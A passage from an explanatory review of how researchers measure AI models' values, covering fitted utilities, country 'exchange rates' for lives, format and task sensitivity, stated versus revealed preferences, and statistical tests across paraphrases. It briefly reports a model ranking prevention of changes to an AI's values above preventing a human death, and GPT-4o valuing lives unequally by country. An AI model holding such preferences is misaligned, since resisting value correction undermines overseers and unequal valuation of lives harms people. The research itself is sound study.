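Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Larger models gave contradictory answers less often. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

They then estimated *exchange rates*, the number of lives in one country that a model would give up for a life in another. By their estimates, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

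Exchange rates magnify small preferences. Suppose that saving N people has a utility of a + b × ln N, where a depends on their country. The exchange rate between two countries is then e^(gap/b), where the gap is the difference between their values of a. If the model picks country X over country Y 76% of the time when the numbers are equal, the gap is about 0.7 (taking the square root in the formula as 1). One life in X is then worth about two in Y if b = 1, but about four if b = 0.5, even though the model picks X 76% of the time in both cases when the numbers are equal.

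Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair among the 11 countries in the original analysis. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

This doesn't prove that the forced choices were noise. If an indifferent model always picks "A", its choices split evenly between the two options once researchers average over both orders. GPT-4o's choices did not split evenly, so something in the content influenced them. Mazeika and colleagues also expected models to profess neutrality, and report that models deny ranking lives when asked directly. They think post-training has taught the models what to say and that forced choices show their underlying preferences, whereas Khan and colleagues think the forced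 choice creates the preference it appears to measure.

A "no preference" answer could mean that the model values the lives equally, that it can't compare them, or that it avoids the subject. Changing the number of lives on each side would help separate these explanations, just as slightly improving a legal career tests whether it and another career were equally good. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save 11 people over 10, whichever countries they come from. If it still answers "no preference", it is probably avoiding the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers but didn't offer a neutral option. Khan and colleagues offered one, but compared only one life with one life.

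Other evidence suggests that models sometimes give neutral answers by default. In *Mind the Gap*, a small Gemma model chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases, and the conflicts were so varied that this is unlikely to reflect a considered judgment on each. The Gemma result doesn't settle what GPT-4o's neutrality means, because equal value is a common moral view about lives but an unusual one about other things.

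### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether exchange rates stay the same when the task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between 50 outcomes from the original study while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason before choosing, and every pair appeared in both orders.

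The broad ranking barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. Finer comparisons were less stable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in the school essay, in two regions in the video script, and in none in the other tasks.

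For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one fitted utility by the other in each of the five settings. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise explains some of this spread. If each estimate were off by about 20%, the largest would be around 1.6 times the smallest even if the true ratio were the same in all five settings. These are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, so they can't be compared directly with the original exchange rates.

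In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues had one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, rank 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%, the rate expected by chance). The small effect of paraphrasing seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' results, but the methods differed. Trhlik and colleagues cancelled out order effects and let the model reason, while Khan and colleagues changed the scale itself and asked for immediate answers. How a model is asked to answer probably affects how easily its answers change.

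A model that chooses differently when writing a Reddit post isn't necessarily inconsistent, because it may be picking what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. Their results are evidence against a single fixed exchange rate that holds everywhere, but they don't show whether the model has good reasons for the differences.

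### Short answers, long answers and choices in context

Most value tests use short answers, but many users read long ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values expressed in short and long answers by five families of small models. For short answers, they inferred the importance of 301 values from the actions the models chose in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

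The two sets of preferences were weakly correlated. Long answers of different lengths also agreed poorly, though answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with those with 5. Post-training improved agreement modestly. Preferences were more stable on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology.

Measurement error must account for some of this. The correlation between two noisy measures can't, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If repeated short tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and repeated long tests at 0.5, the expected correlation between short and long tests is at most √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55, even for a model whose values never change. The order of arguments is also an odd measure of importance, since a writer may save the strongest point for last. Still, a ranking of values from one-word answers is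 clearly a poor guide to what these models emphasise in an essay.

*Mind the Gap* compares *stated preferences*, which a model gives when asked which of two values matters more, with *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from its choices in dilemmas. It covers 24 models and 16 values. When the models had to pick a side in both tests, agreement between the two resulting rankings of values varied widely across models. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions about values, agreement rose considerably. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

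The method discards neutral answers before it ranks the values, which explains much of this pattern. Dropping weak preferences from the abstract questions leaves the firm ones, which predict choices better. But the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. 16 values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, and each value appears in an average of 1.5. A low correlation between rankings based on so few comparisons doesn't show that a model contradicts itself. The discarded answers may be the most interesting part for a study of pluralism, because "depends" is often the right answer to an abstract question about privacy and safety.

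Fitted preferences may also fail to influence what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models did better work for outcomes they had ranked high than for outcomes they had ranked low. Across 8,400 blind comparisons, they did not reliably do so. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more often named their highest-utility outcome when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Both results can be true, because naming a favourite is closer to the original test than working harder for it.

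### Dividing the variation

Researchers can measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording. For one yes/no question, the total variance is the variance of the yes share across wordings plus the average variance within each wording, as it is for groups of people.

| Share of yes answers | Four wordings | Overall | Variance between wordings | Variance within wordings |
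|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split model | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Partly wording-driven | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wording-driven | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

Chance creates some variance between wordings even for the split model, about 0.02 with ten runs per wording and 0.002 with 100. Researchers should subtract this before attributing the rest to wording. Low variance is only a minimum requirement, because a model that answers by coin toss gets the same result as the split model.

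A change in wording or format can push the answers to different questions in opposite directions. Suppose a model says yes to face recognition 90% of the time in one format and 10% in another, and does the reverse for phone tracking. The average is then 50% for each format and for each question, which hides how heavily every answer depends on the format. Researchers therefore have to report the *interaction*, the part of the variation specific to particular combinations of question and format.

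Averaging over formats cancels a model's preference for the option labeled A, but it can also hide inconsistency. It can produce a ranking of values that the model never followed, or make two firm and opposite answers look moderate. *GYROval* describes an earlier study in which YandexGPT and GigaChat chose firmly individualist options in some scenarios and firmly collectivist ones in others, so their mean scores would have made them look moderate. A user who sends one wording gets one of the extreme answers. Along with the average, a report should give the range across formats and the share of questions on which the majority answer flips.

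Repeating the same prompt does little to solve the problem. For one question, the error in the overall yes share has a variance of roughly

variance between wordings / number of wordings + variance within wordings / total number of runs

For the partly wording-driven model, 100 runs give a typical error of 12 percentage points when split evenly across 4 wordings, but 6 points when spread across 25. Even unlimited runs of the original 4 wordings would leave an error of 11 points. In *GYROval*, most models run at temperature 0 gave almost identical replies on repeated runs, so 6,750 replies from a typical model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

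### Testing whether a difference is real

The same issue can invalidate tests of statistical significance. Suppose 50 simulated residents answer one question about cameras in a high-crime area and another about cameras in a low-crime area. If the wording of one question happens to make the model more favourable to cameras, it may shift most of the 50 answers at once. A standard test would treat those shifts as independent evidence, although the same wording caused them.

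Helm and Priebe showed this with simulated shoppers. They wrote 50 paraphrases of a request to buy sneakers, split them into two halves and tested whether the shoppers responded differently to each half. Both halves were about sneakers, so a test with a 5% error rate should have found a difference 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, the sign test found one 31% to 72% of the time for nine of the ten models, the exception being a model that always said yes.

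Their alternative treats the wording, not the simulated person, as the unit of evidence:

1. For each wording, calculate the average difference between the two conditions across all the simulated people.
2. Average these differences over the wordings.
3. Flip the sign of each wording's difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often the flipped average is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

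Random flips will rarely match the result if the high-crime version raises support under every wording, but they often will if it raises support under half the wordings and lowers it under the rest. In the sneaker test with 50 shoppers, this method found false differences 2% to 8% of the time.

The method needs enough wordings. With five, the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs and two of them always match the most extreme result. Six wordings lower it to about 3%. Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots using 50 shoppers and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. They detected a difference every time with 20 wordings and 5 runs of each, but only 49% of the time with 5 wordings and 20 runs of each.

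A significant result still applies only to the model tested. One 8-billion-parameter model leaned towards sneakers and another of the same size towards boots. The result also depends on which phrases the researcher accepts as paraphrases. The sneaker list included "running shoes", which some sneaker buyers don't want. Choosing paraphrases is harder with values, because "face recognition" and "biometric surveillance" can describe the same cameras but invite different judgments. Researchers who treat the two terms as paraphrases will count any difference in the answers as noise, rather than as an effect of framing that needs explaining.
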